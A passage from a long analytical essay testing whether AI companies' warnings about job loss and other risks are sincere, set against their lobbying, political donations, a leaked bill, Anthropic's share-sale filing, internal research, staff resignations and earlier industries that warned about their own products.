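A company may also support a mild rule because it would replace a harsher one. If state laws are about to cost a company $200 million a year, and a federal law would cancel them and cost it $50 million a year, the company would save $150 million a year if the federal law passed. Its spokesman could still truthfully say that the law it supports would cost it money. To judge whether the company would gain, it is more useful to compare the law with the rules that would otherwise apply than with no rules at all.

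The companies have differed most clearly over state laws. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder successor that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

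On the capture reading, Anthropic backed SB 53, a law whose main duties it was already carrying out, and gained a reputation for responsibility while taking on little new work. This is plausible, but it is less plausible that the company was trying to crush start-ups, because the law puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. On the good-faith reading, Anthropic supported what it had said was necessary and accepted legal penalties for failing to do what had been voluntary.

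Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed state regulation of AI, arguing that a patchwork of laws would be hard to comply with. The difficulty is real, since a model released in one state is available in all of them. But Congress had passed no general AI law, so removing the state laws would have left developers with very few rules. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI laws. Altman's warnings about the dangers of AI fit poorly with OpenAI's request that the federal government override state laws, unless the company also worked hard for a strong federal law.

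### Election money

The AI industry's election spending is far larger than its disclosed lobbying spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterm elections of November 2026. Some of the money went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Some went to non-profit groups that don't have to reveal their donors, so the true total may be higher. The Campaign Legal Center, which favours stricter limits on political money, compares this spending to that of the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily on elections to avoid regulation.

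The best-known AI super PAC, Leading the Future, favours faster development with fewer restrictions. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Puts $20M Behind Pro-Regulation Political Group for 2026 Midterms*, the group planned to support 30 to 50 candidates and wanted transparency rules for advanced models, a federal framework for governing AI, and export controls on chips.

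The donation is almost 13 times what Anthropic spent on lobbying in the first quarter. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Most of it is, but this donation is an exception. The donation also brought Anthropic into open conflict with an administration that could hurt it. Sacks, the White House adviser, had already accused the company of hiring staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026).

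Each of the group's aims could serve Anthropic's business interests. The company already publishes much of what a transparency law would require, and export controls slow down its Chinese competitors. But it could have pursued chip controls alone, with much less hostility from Washington, and it risked retaliation by opposing the better-funded side. That makes the donation decent evidence that Anthropic's leaders care about safety rules, or at least about Anthropic being the company that supports them. It isn't evidence that they care about job loss, because none of the group's listed aims concerns jobs. If Amodei regards mass unemployment as one of the main dangers of AI, it is fair to ask why his company's largest political gift didn't address it. He may sincerely think that the other dangers are worse.

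### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The text was meant only for legislators, so it is unusually good evidence of what the company wanted when it wasn't trying to impress the public.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that under the leaked bill, organisations that evaluate models for danger would need no licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

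Four months earlier, Anthropic had published a framework for advanced AI that called for independent evaluation and for government authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. The leaked text includes both in some form, but it would require the government to prove imminent catastrophe in court, so the government could rarely use that authority. Anthropic had thus asked for more in public than it was drafting in private, which is the kind of gap this comparison is meant to reveal.

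The capture reading is that an established developer wrote a weak federal rule that would cancel state laws that might have been stricter. Sacks instead claims that Anthropic uses alarm to multiply state rules against start-ups, and the two accounts can hardly both be true of the same bill. The good-faith reading is that Congress had failed for years to pass anything, that a modest law might win enough votes, and that a draft is a starting point for bargaining. Even then, the company could have offered a weak federal law as a minimum and left the states free to go further.

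Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. This may have been a drafting mistake, but it favoured the company, which announced the correction only after the leak. The rewritten text will be better evidence of the company's intent than its explanation. If the new text leaves laws like SB 53 in force, the mistake was probably genuine. If it cancels them in more careful language, the private bill was a better guide than the public framework to what the company wants.

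## Comparing warnings with legal filings, company research and money spent

Anthropic's leaked bill was good evidence because the company had not written it for the public. Companies do write share-sale documents for the public, but investors can sue over their contents, so these documents are harder to fake than an interview. The same is true of research a company publishes that contradicts its leader's forecast, sales it turns down, and statements from staff who lose money by making them.

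### What Anthropic told investors under legal liability

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, or S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The S-1 must include risk factors, the dangers to the business that could make the shares a bad investment. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. Anthropic had submitted a confidential draft on 1 June and announced this the same day, before Amodei repeated his unemployment figures on ABC News that month.

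Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if a company's registration statement misstated or left out something important. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and they can recover up to the price they paid. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, offered 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, so a serious misstatement could in theory cost the company around $60 billion. US law protects listed companies from some lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, but that protection doesn't cover a first share sale.

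The law also covers opinions. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sentence beginning "we believe" counts as false if the company doesn't believe it. A chief executive who gives an insincere forecast in an interview risks very little, but an insincere opinion in a registration statement breaks the law, and a lawsuit may force the company to hand over internal emails. Lying is therefore riskier than making an honest mistake, which is the condition for a costly signal.

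Lawyers also list every risk they can think of, because leaving one out may bring a lawsuit, while listing one that never happens does the company almost no harm. Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, against 15,600 in Meta's and 50,400 in that of Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company. Quantinuum has no reason to warn of extinction or mass unemployment, so much of the length of Anthropic's list is probably ordinary caution. That a danger is listed is therefore poor evidence that the company thinks it likely.

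*Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports that the prospectus presents job loss, like other social harms, as a possible cost to Anthropic. This is because a prospectus describes risks to investors, who would have no financial reason to object if AI put 10 million people out of work while the company's sales doubled. Public anger, however, can hurt sales. Before the filing appeared, Gizmodo relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic would describe hostility to AI and to data centres as a key risk.

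| Subject | Amodei, speaking or writing for the public | Anthropic, in the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | half of entry-level office jobs, and 10 to 20 percent unemployment | a harm that might become a cost to the company |
| Pace of economic change | AI is a "general labor substitute for humans" | "we believe" AI will rapidly transform every sector |
| Inequality | perhaps a lasting underclass | AI could concentrate wealth and power within and between countries |
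| Human extinction | a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI destroys humanity | "concerns have been raised" |

The wording in the last column matters legally. Anthropic states as its own belief that AI will change the economy more than industrialisation or electricity did, in a passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). On extinction, the company says only that people inside and outside it have raised concerns, which would be true even if none of its executives shared them. Journalists at Semafor had been curious how lawyers would phrase this risk and tried drafting it themselves in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the company, concludes from a close reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

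The sentence about transforming every sector is therefore better evidence that Anthropic's leaders expect large and rapid economic effects than any interview. But it doesn't imply that they expect mass unemployment, since electricity also transformed every sector and left most people in work. Courts also tend to dismiss very general optimism as too vague for an investor to rely on, which lowers the legal risk of exaggerating.

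The calmer tone of the prospectus is weak evidence on whether the warnings are sincere or marketing. People who see them as marketing can argue that the prospectus includes only as much of the forecast as lawyers would approve. But a sincere company would also hesitate to print a figure such as 20 percent unemployment, because investors might sue over it, and Amodei himself says only that it "could" happen.

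Anthropic also tells investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that the company also lists Amodei's reputation among its risks. These admissions do little to show that he is sincere, although they seem to support the idea that the warnings are statements against interest. People can sue over a harm only if it happens, so a leader who thinks the danger is real expects more lawsuits than one who thinks it is imaginary. The expected legal cost is therefore lower for an insincere speaker, whereas a costly signal should cost that speaker more. The legal risk also hardly applies to warnings about jobs, because a junior analyst whose employer buys Claude has no obvious legal claim against Anthropic.

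OpenAI has not published a prospectus, and its share sale is likely to come in 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*. The same legal test will then apply to Altman's new optimism about jobs. Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, already publish risk factors every year. Since 2018 Microsoft has included a sentence saying that its AI might harm its reputation if people object to its effects on employment, among other issues. Suleyman's forecast suggests a much bigger problem for the company. Microsoft charges for much of its office software by the number of users, so it would lose income if AI did most of their work and employers then cut staff.

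### Anthropic's economists and its chief executive

Anthropic started its Economic Index in February 2025 to measure which tasks people use Claude for, based on anonymised records. By September, people using the Claude app handed over whole tasks in about half of their conversations and worked through the task with Claude in most of the rest. Businesses that had built Claude into their own software handed over whole tasks about three quarters of the time.

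McCrory's July essay drew on 18 months of this research. Lichtenberg reports in *Fortune* that McCrory compared people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates with people in less exposed jobs, and found that unemployment had not risen faster in the exposed group. McCrory attributed this to AI's "stubbornly jagged" abilities, meaning that a model may do one task very well and fail at the next. No occupation in the Labor Department's catalogue has all its tasks handled by Claude. He also found that people with more expertise succeed more often with Claude and recover better from its mistakes. Their expertise would matter less if Claude simply replaced them.

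His comparison detects layoffs better than it detects reduced hiring. The government's household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so it doesn't count a graduate who has never worked in an office as an unemployed accountant or analyst. Amodei's scenario begins with a fall in hiring, and unemployment in exposed occupations could stay flat during that stage. The weaker hiring of young people that McCrory also reported is more relevant to the forecast.

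Anthropic's willingness to let McCrory publish this is mildly reassuring. A company that used job loss only as advertising would have little reason to pay for research that makes its chief executive look hasty, or to publish data that outsiders can use against it. Brynjolfsson's team used those data in its study of young workers. But by July Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and an essay saying that AI had not raised unemployment would have reassured nervous customers and officials. With Amodei raising the alarm and McCrory calming people down, Anthropic will be able to say that one of them was right whatever happens.

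The research counts more against the speed of the change Amodei forecasts than against its size. McCrory's prediction covers one year, while Amodei's window runs to 2030. McCrory also accepted that standard economic models would allow for an abrupt break of the kind Amodei fears if AI began to automate innovation itself. Anthropic intends to do something very like this. Mowshowitz describes the core of its business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

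*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Anthropic's share sale, cites a June report by the company's own institute that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that goes into its products and systems, and that the typical engineer was producing about eight times as much per day as in 2024. Anthropic's staff has grown over the same period, so employers don't always use such gains to cut staff. But Anthropic is an unusual employer because it is growing fast and has plenty of work to do. An accounting firm with a fixed list of clients might cut jobs instead.

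### What investors and customers hear

In August the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market, the revenue it would have if it captured every possible sale, was worth more than $30 trillion a year. The whole US economy produces about $32.5 trillion a year. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'* that Anthropic reportedly based the figure on all the work AI models could do, instead of on what firms spend on software. One venture capitalist told her that the market for a product that does a job from start to finish is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

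Companies often produce such figures before selling shares. Uber claimed a $6 trillion market in 2019 by counting every mile people travelled by car or public transport. The venture capitalist expected professional investors to ignore the number and build their own forecasts, but thought small investors might believe it.

A market of that size would come from the job losses Amodei warns about, since the money Anthropic could earn is the wages that workers would lose. When Anthropic's valuation reached $380 billion, or 27 times its annualised revenue, ION Analytics, which covers corporate deals, wrote that the main uncertainty was whether the company would sell software or take over whole service industries. A leader who sincerely expected Anthropic to take over those industries would tell investors and the public the same thing, so the match doesn't prove that Amodei is insincere. But it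 makes it hard to describe his forecast as an admission that hurts his company.

Anthropic's revenue targets don't show how many jobs it expects to replace. ION Analytics puts the company's 2029 target at $148 billion. Suppose a junior office worker costs an employer $60,000 a year, and the employer would pay a fifth of that, $12,000, for software that did the whole job. Anthropic would then reach its target by replacing about 12 million workers. It could also do so by charging about $1,500 a year for each of 100 million workers the software helped, and none of them would need to lose a job.

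Its sales so far fit the second possibility better. Nolan reports that annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion at the end of July 2026. If all of the $65 billion came from replacing workers at $12,000 each, Claude would already have replaced more than 5 million people worldwide, and economists would probably have noticed.

AI companies usually promise to save their customers time. Anthropic's customer story about the drug company Novo Nordisk describes cutting the time needed to prepare clinical reports from more than ten weeks to ten minutes, but readers have to infer what this means for the people who used to write them. OpenAI was more direct about jobs, saying that the AI assistant at Klarna, a Swedish payments company, was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In 2025 Klarna's chief executive said the company had cut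 costs too far at the expense of quality, and it began hiring customer service staff again. Klarna's reversal is a reason to be skeptical of other claims in sales material about replacing whole jobs, including any that seem to confirm an AI company leader's forecast.

### Money pledged and sales turned down

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, according to a *Fortune* article on the company's share structure. A founder with a $10 billion stake would keep $2 billion. If an alarming interview raised the company's value by 1 percent, that founder would keep $20 million of the $100 million gain. The pledge weakens the motive to exaggerate, but a founder who cares about the causes receiving the other $80 million still has a reason to want it.

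The founders could also give away the money and keep control of the company. According to Anthropic, they will jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters and no right to profits. If they keep the pledge, it will be strong evidence that they are not mainly after personal wealth. It will be almost no evidence about their view of the labour market, because the pledge costs them the same whether unemployment in 2030 is 4 percent or 20 percent.

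In February 2026 Anthropic promised to cover any rise in household electricity prices that its data centres cause. Microsoft had made a similar promise in January. These promises may cost a lot, but they also help the companies get permission to build. They don't show how worried a company's leader is about job loss, because Microsoft's Satya Nadella is much calmer about it than Anthropic's Dario Amodei, yet their companies made nearly the same offer.

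Spending on workers would be more relevant, but much of it goes to research and training. Anthropic gives grants for research on AI's economic effects. In 2025 Microsoft promised schools, colleges and non-profit groups $4 billion over five years, partly as its own AI and cloud services. Neither programme replaces the wages of someone who has lost a job.

Anthropic could not do that alone on the scale of its forecast. Mowshowitz calculates that it has about $131 billion on hand. If unemployment reached 10 percent, the low end of Amodei's range, about 10 million more people would be out of work in the United States, and the money would cover a single payment of $13,100 to each of them. So the company isn't merely being evasive when it says that governments must act. But it could easily afford to wager $1 billion, less than 1 percent of its cash, on its own forecast, and listeners would learn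 far more from that than from its grants.

The clearest case of Anthropic turning down sales is Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found serious flaws in widely used software. In April 2026 the company kept it off general sale and gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. It also offered them up to $100 million in free use. Altman called this marketing and compared it to announcing a bomb and then selling people a shelter. Other critics suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve such a large model to everyone, in which case it gave up little by limiting sales. According to Mills, Anthropic has since acknowledged in its prospectus that it had underestimated how much computing power it would need, which gives that suspicion some support.

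Both explanations could be true of the same model. Even on the most generous interpretation, Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because of the danger of cyberattacks. It made no similar choice about jobs, and in early 2026 it released the add-ons for office work that sent software companies' shares down. Anthropic could argue that employers would otherwise have bought a rival's version. But the same argument applies to Mythos, whose abilities other developers were also likely to match, and Anthropic still held it back for a while.

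### How companies kept earlier promises

A company risks little by making a promise it is unlikely to have to keep. In 2023 and 2024 sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, made voluntary AI safety commitments to the White House. Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored the companies' public conduct against those commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average score was just over half, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The average for protecting models from theft was 17 percent, though the researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, and companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret.

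OpenAI did worse on a more expensive promise. In July 2023 it said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Less than a year later it disbanded the team responsible, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to that share.

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough. A hostile post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, similarly accuses the company of quietly weakening the policy over time. Anthropic's defenders reply that a company learns which rules are workable only by trying them, and that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead.

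By June 2026 Anthropic was recommending that the world keep the option to slow down or pause AI development, provided that its competitors did the same. It published this recommendation three days after submitting its draft filing to sell shares. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing". Mowshowitz finds the same condition in the prospectus, where Anthropic does not offer to slow down alone.

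If companies keep about half of what they promise, a pledge of $1 billion for displaced workers has an expected cost of about $500 million. An insincere company could more easily afford to make that pledge, so it would be weaker evidence that the company is sincere. Listeners should give more weight to money that a company has already paid out.

### Staff who gave something up

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, when the company was weeks away from publishing its prospectus. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) adds that he left the industry, and that Anthropic's head of alignment science, the study of how to make AI do what people intend, agreed with him the next day. Employees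 who leave usually forfeit any shares they have not yet earned, so resigning then probably cost him a lot of money.

Coxon's statement that the danger "is not a marketing stunt" is fairly good evidence that many people inside these companies believe AI is extremely powerful. However, he was writing about extinction. Working on pretraining gives a researcher a good view of how fast models improve, but no special knowledge of whether a law firm will hire fewer trainees.

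Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger financial risk when he left OpenAI in 2024, having lost confidence that it would act responsibly as its systems grew more powerful. OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, though by his account the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After journalists exposed the terms, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares, but he didn't know that when he refused. Few people who privately thought the danger was exaggerated would have made that choice.

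He has since written about jobs too. In April 2025 he, Scott Alexander and three others published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop. *AI 2027* describes a late 2026 in which AI has begun to take some jobs and create others, and junior software engineers are struggling to find work. That is close to what the payroll data show and much milder than the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs, though the scenario becomes far more drastic in the following year.

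Of the departures from OpenAI, Tom Cunningham's bears most directly on employment. He was an economic researcher who left in 2025. That December, *Wired* reported that he had told colleagues the team was caught between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm. It also reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, a claim the company disputed. If Cunningham was right, OpenAI saw more advantage in reassuring people about jobs than in alarming them, even before Altman changed his message. That would be evidence against the view that frightening forecasts are simply good advertising, and a reason to treat Altman's later optimism with caution.

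Other staff may have doubts they can't voice. The Effective Altruism Forum post alleges that Anthropic, too, had departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, and that one of its co-founders later misdescribed those agreements. An economist who had signed one could not safely say that the company's public forecasts, alarming or reassuring, didn't match its data.

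## Comparing with earlier industries that warned about their own products

Former employees can tell outsiders what people inside an AI company believe, but not how such warnings usually turn out. Older cases help with that because their outcomes are now known. In the 1960s, a maker of factory machines warned of mass job loss. DuPont, Philip Morris and Facebook each eventually asked for rules on products they had defended, and OpenAI held back a language model in 2019 because it might be dangerous. The same questions apply to each case: what the company said, what it lost by saying so, what it wanted from government, who gained, and whether the warning was true.

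### The machine maker who warned about automation

John I. Snyder Jr. ran U.S. Industries, which made automatic machines for factories as well as equipment for oil fields, aircraft and dairies. In 1963 he told a Senate committee that automation was eliminating 40,000 American jobs a week, or more than 2 million a year. UAW *Solidarity* (1963), the newspaper of the United Auto Workers union, noted that this was ten times what a government productivity expert had estimated a few days earlier. Snyder called the failure to see the problem "a moral breakdown of the gravest dimensions". He also wanted people to count "silent firings", meaning workers whom factories would have hired if machines had not taken the jobs. Amodei's scenario also begins with employers not opening new posts.

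Snyder's company was best known for a modest machine, the TransfeRobot 200. According to Assembly Magazine, it was a tabletop device with an arm that moved in and out and a wrist that could hold a gripper or an oiling valve. Factories used it to oil clock bearings and to put small parts into electric typewriters. Anyone who heard Snyder's forecast and then saw the machine might reasonably have thought that the forecast exaggerated what it could do.

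Much of Snyder's testimony attacked what he called myths, including the belief that building and maintaining the machines would create enough new jobs. He replied that nobody would buy a machine that needed as many people to build and run it as it replaced. That is correct, but it leaves out the jobs created when people spend the money the machine saves. Suppose a machine replaces ten workers who earn $5,000 a year each, and costs its owner $20,000 a year, enough to pay four people to build and service it. The factory saves $30,000. Customers get some of that through lower prices and the owner keeps the rest, and when they spend it they pay for other people's work, perhaps another six jobs.

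Snyder's conclusion would still hold if nobody spent the $30,000, as can happen in a weak economy, or if machines also made whatever people bought with it. Amodei's description of AI as a "general labor substitute" implies that machines will do the new work too, a claim Snyder needed but did not defend.

Snyder also backed his warning with money. In February 1962 he announced that his company would pay "dues" on its automated machines to a foundation for displaced workers. The company was setting up the foundation with the International Association of Machinists, a trade union. According to *Computers and Automation* (1962), a trade magazine, the company would pay monthly for one year after each sale or lease, and Snyder expected the payments to total between $25 and $1,000 a machine. Factory workers earned about $107 a week in early 1965, so $25 was a little more than one day's pay.

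The dues were small, but they compare well with what AI companies have offered. Anthropic discusses a levy on AI use only for a time of record unemployment, whereas Snyder's company agreed to pay at once, and his competitors paid nothing. Since the company owed the money whether or not 40,000 jobs a week were disappearing, the dues are poor evidence that he believed the figure, though better evidence that he cared about the people his machines replaced. He also stood to gain, because factories could install his machines more easily if the unions did not fight them. The magazine's item about the dues also described the TransfeRobot as a low-cost device, and many of the magazine's readers were possible customers.

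Snyder wanted government to take a leading role in solving the problem. He said that no company or group of companies had the resources to carry the burden alone, which is also Anthropic's position. The UAW account contains a call for new economic and social ideas but no detailed programme. Its editors asked why a man whose profits would probably rise with automation would warn about it, and answered with his own complaint that people found it easier to deny the problem than to solve it. The union had its own interest in the warning, because it was preparing to bargain with the carmakers and a manufacturer of the machines was a very useful witness.

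Snyder did gain influence. Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in 1964, and President Johnson appointed him to it. After Snyder died in April 1965, Thomas J. Watson Jr., the head of IBM, replaced him. Watson joined the discussions but dissociated himself from every recommendation about computers because IBM made and sold them. He went further than the advisers in the coin-jar experiments, who gave advice even when listeners knew about their conflict of interest.

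The forecast was wrong for the 1960s. Robinson (1965), in *Machines Haven't Licked Man Yet*, a Detroit Free Press article, recalled predictions from 1957 and 1958 that unemployment would reach 10 percent in 1965. It was below 5 percent, and factories had added more than a million production workers in three years. Robinson wrote that Snyder had no meaningful statistics for his figure of 40,000 jobs a week. The economy was losing 1.5 to 2 million jobs a year for all reasons, including bankruptcies, obsolete factories and changes in what people bought, while creating 2.5 to 3.5 million. Snyder's figure comes to about 2 million a year, so he may have blamed automation for all the lost jobs. Labor Department economists put the loss in manufacturing during the 1950s at 187,000 jobs a year, roughly a tenth of his number.

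The commission published its answer, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966. It explained that unemployment falls only when output grows faster than the combined growth of productivity and the labour force, with an allowance for shorter working hours. Output grew by 2.4 percent a year between 1953 and 1960, and another 0.4 points a year would have kept unemployment from rising. After 1960 growth averaged slightly more than 4.5 percent, and unemployment fell from 5.6 percent to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965. The commission concluded that weak demand, not faster technological progress, had caused the high unemployment of the late 1950s. Robinson's figures support this, since productivity grew faster after 1960 than before, while unemployment was falling.

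Government action probably doesn't explain why Snyder's forecast failed. The government's main remedy was a tax cut, which President Kennedy had proposed before Snyder testified. The cut was meant to raise spending in general, and it would have done little good if machines had been making workers unnecessary.

The commission found some grounds for his worry. Coal mining had lost 46 percent of its jobs in seven years, and whole towns had suffered. With unemployment near 4 percent, the commission recommended public jobs for the long-term unemployed and a minimum income for families. Anthropic's policy framework, by contrast, reserves a basic income for unemployment above historical peaks. Five members of the commission, three of them union leaders, still complained that the report lacked urgency.

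The commission's best-known sentence is "Technology eliminates jobs, not work." Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014), an economics blog post, judges that the claim held for the 1960s and adds that people dispute whether it will stay true. The commission looked only ten years ahead.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, questioned the science. It also promised Congress, and later newspaper readers, that it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they endangered health.

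DuPont then maintained for more than a decade that the evidence was not good enough. In 1980 it helped organise an industry alliance against further limits. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the next year DuPont endorsed an international cap. But on 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later a panel of scientists reported new losses of ozone, and before the end of the month DuPont announced that it would phase out the chemicals.

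The danger to the ozone layer was real, and the 1987 Montreal treaty has put the layer on course to recover. But the warning came from outsiders, and DuPont took 14 years to agree with it. DuPont's old promise resembles Anthropic's plan to support new taxes if unemployment passes a certain level. Both depend on a condition, and DuPont kept the right to decide when its condition had been met. Such a promise is worth much more if it includes a specific number and someone else does the measuring.

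The phase-out cost DuPont less than it appeared to. CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, around 2 percent of its sales, and the company was ahead of most competitors in developing substitutes, which it could sell for several times the price of CFCs. A cap can also raise profits on the old product. If a producer sells 100 tonnes at a profit of $1,000 each, it earns $100,000. If a treaty halves production and scarcity raises the profit to $3,000 a tonne, it earns $150,000. Congress put a tax on CFCs in 1989, partly to capture this windfall. DuPont also preferred a treaty to an American law because a treaty would bind its foreign competitors. The company's commercial interest did not make the substitutes less necessary or the treaty less useful.

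### Tobacco, from denial to regulation

On 4 January 1954 the main American cigarette companies, including Philip Morris, published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in more than 400 newspapers. Researchers had recently produced tumours on mice with cigarette tar. The companies replied that there was no proof smoking caused lung cancer and that they believed their products were not harmful to health. They promised to put their customers' health above every other consideration and to pay for research.

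Tobacco companies disputed the harms of smoking for more than four decades. In 1994 the heads of seven of them told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public and ordered them to publish corrections. They fought the order in court until 2017. Smoking still kills more than 400,000 Americans a year.

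Liggett, a smaller rival, broke ranks first, admitting in a 1997 settlement with the states that smoking causes cancer and that nicotine is addictive. Philip Morris followed in 1999, acknowledging on its website the medical consensus that smoking causes cancer. Soon afterwards it began to support a law giving the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over cigarettes, although it had joined the lawsuit that stopped the agency from taking that power on its own. Congress passed the law in 2009.

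Philip Morris's competitors mostly opposed the bill, and some called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after the company's main brand. Philip Morris sold about half the cigarettes in the country. The law restricted advertising, which smaller brands needed more than Marlboro did, and made it harder to introduce new products. It also barred the FDA from banning cigarettes outright or removing all their nicotine. But Philip Morris had to pay about half of the fees that fund the regulator, because the law divides them by market share.

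Several large health organisations supported the same bill because they expected it to save lives. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that benefit when a town closes its bars on Sundays. The Baptists want people to stay sober, and the bootleggers want less competition. Philip Morris's interest in the law is a good reason to read its exemptions closely, but it doesn't show that the health organisations were wrong to support it. Likewise, a levy on AI could be sensible even if it suited Anthropic.

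### Facebook's call for rules and OpenAI's GPT-2

Mark Zuckerberg asked for regulation in a *Washington Post* article in March 2019. He said the internet needed new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and people's right to move their data between services, and he agreed with legislators who told him Facebook had too much power over speech. Two weeks earlier, a gunman had broadcast the murder of worshippers in Christchurch on Facebook. Facebook was also under federal investigation after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on up to 87 million of its users, and paid a $5 billion penalty that summer.

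Like Philip Morris, Zuckerberg described harm that others had already found. He proposed that other countries adopt privacy rules like Europe's, which Facebook already had to follow, so the extra cost would fall more heavily on smaller American companies. If governments wrote the rules on content, they would also share the blame for what appeared online. Meanwhile, trade associations that Facebook belonged to were trying to narrow California's new privacy law. Five years later Congress had still not passed a general privacy law, so his request had cost the company almost nothing.

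The clearest early example from an AI company came a month before his article, in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue text in convincing English. The company said it would not release the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released a small version instead, then progressively larger ones. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, and five others wrote the paper describing the model.

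OpenAI had nothing to sell at the time, so holding the model back cost it no revenue. The decision did annoy researchers, who could not check the results, and some accused the company of seeking publicity. The announcement got far more coverage than a routine release would have. In March OpenAI set up a company that could take outside investment, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. That timing fits the view that the announcement was marketing, but it can't settle the question, and the same is true of the timing of Amodei's later warnings. OpenAI asked governments only to monitor the technology more systematically.

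By August two computer scientists from Brown University had built a copy of GPT-2 with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full model in November and reported no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 did not do the harm that OpenAI had feared, but later models did some of it, and since 2024 the company has repeatedly reported banning accounts that used ChatGPT for covert political campaigns. OpenAI was right in 2019 about how people would use such software, but it expected the harm years too early and from the wrong model. It would have been a mistake to dismiss the whole idea as a stunt in November 2019 because GPT-2 had not done the feared harm. Anthropic had a stronger reason to limit the release of Mythos, because that model had already found real flaws in other companies' software.

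### How often sellers warn and how often they deny

No complete count exists of how companies respond when their products may be harmful, but in the best-known cases they denied the harm. Asbestos manufacturers hid evidence of lung disease from the 1930s onwards. The makers of leaded petrol defended it for half a century. Exxon's own scientists forecast global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, while the company publicly emphasised the uncertainty. In each case an admission would have brought lawsuits, regulation or lower sales.

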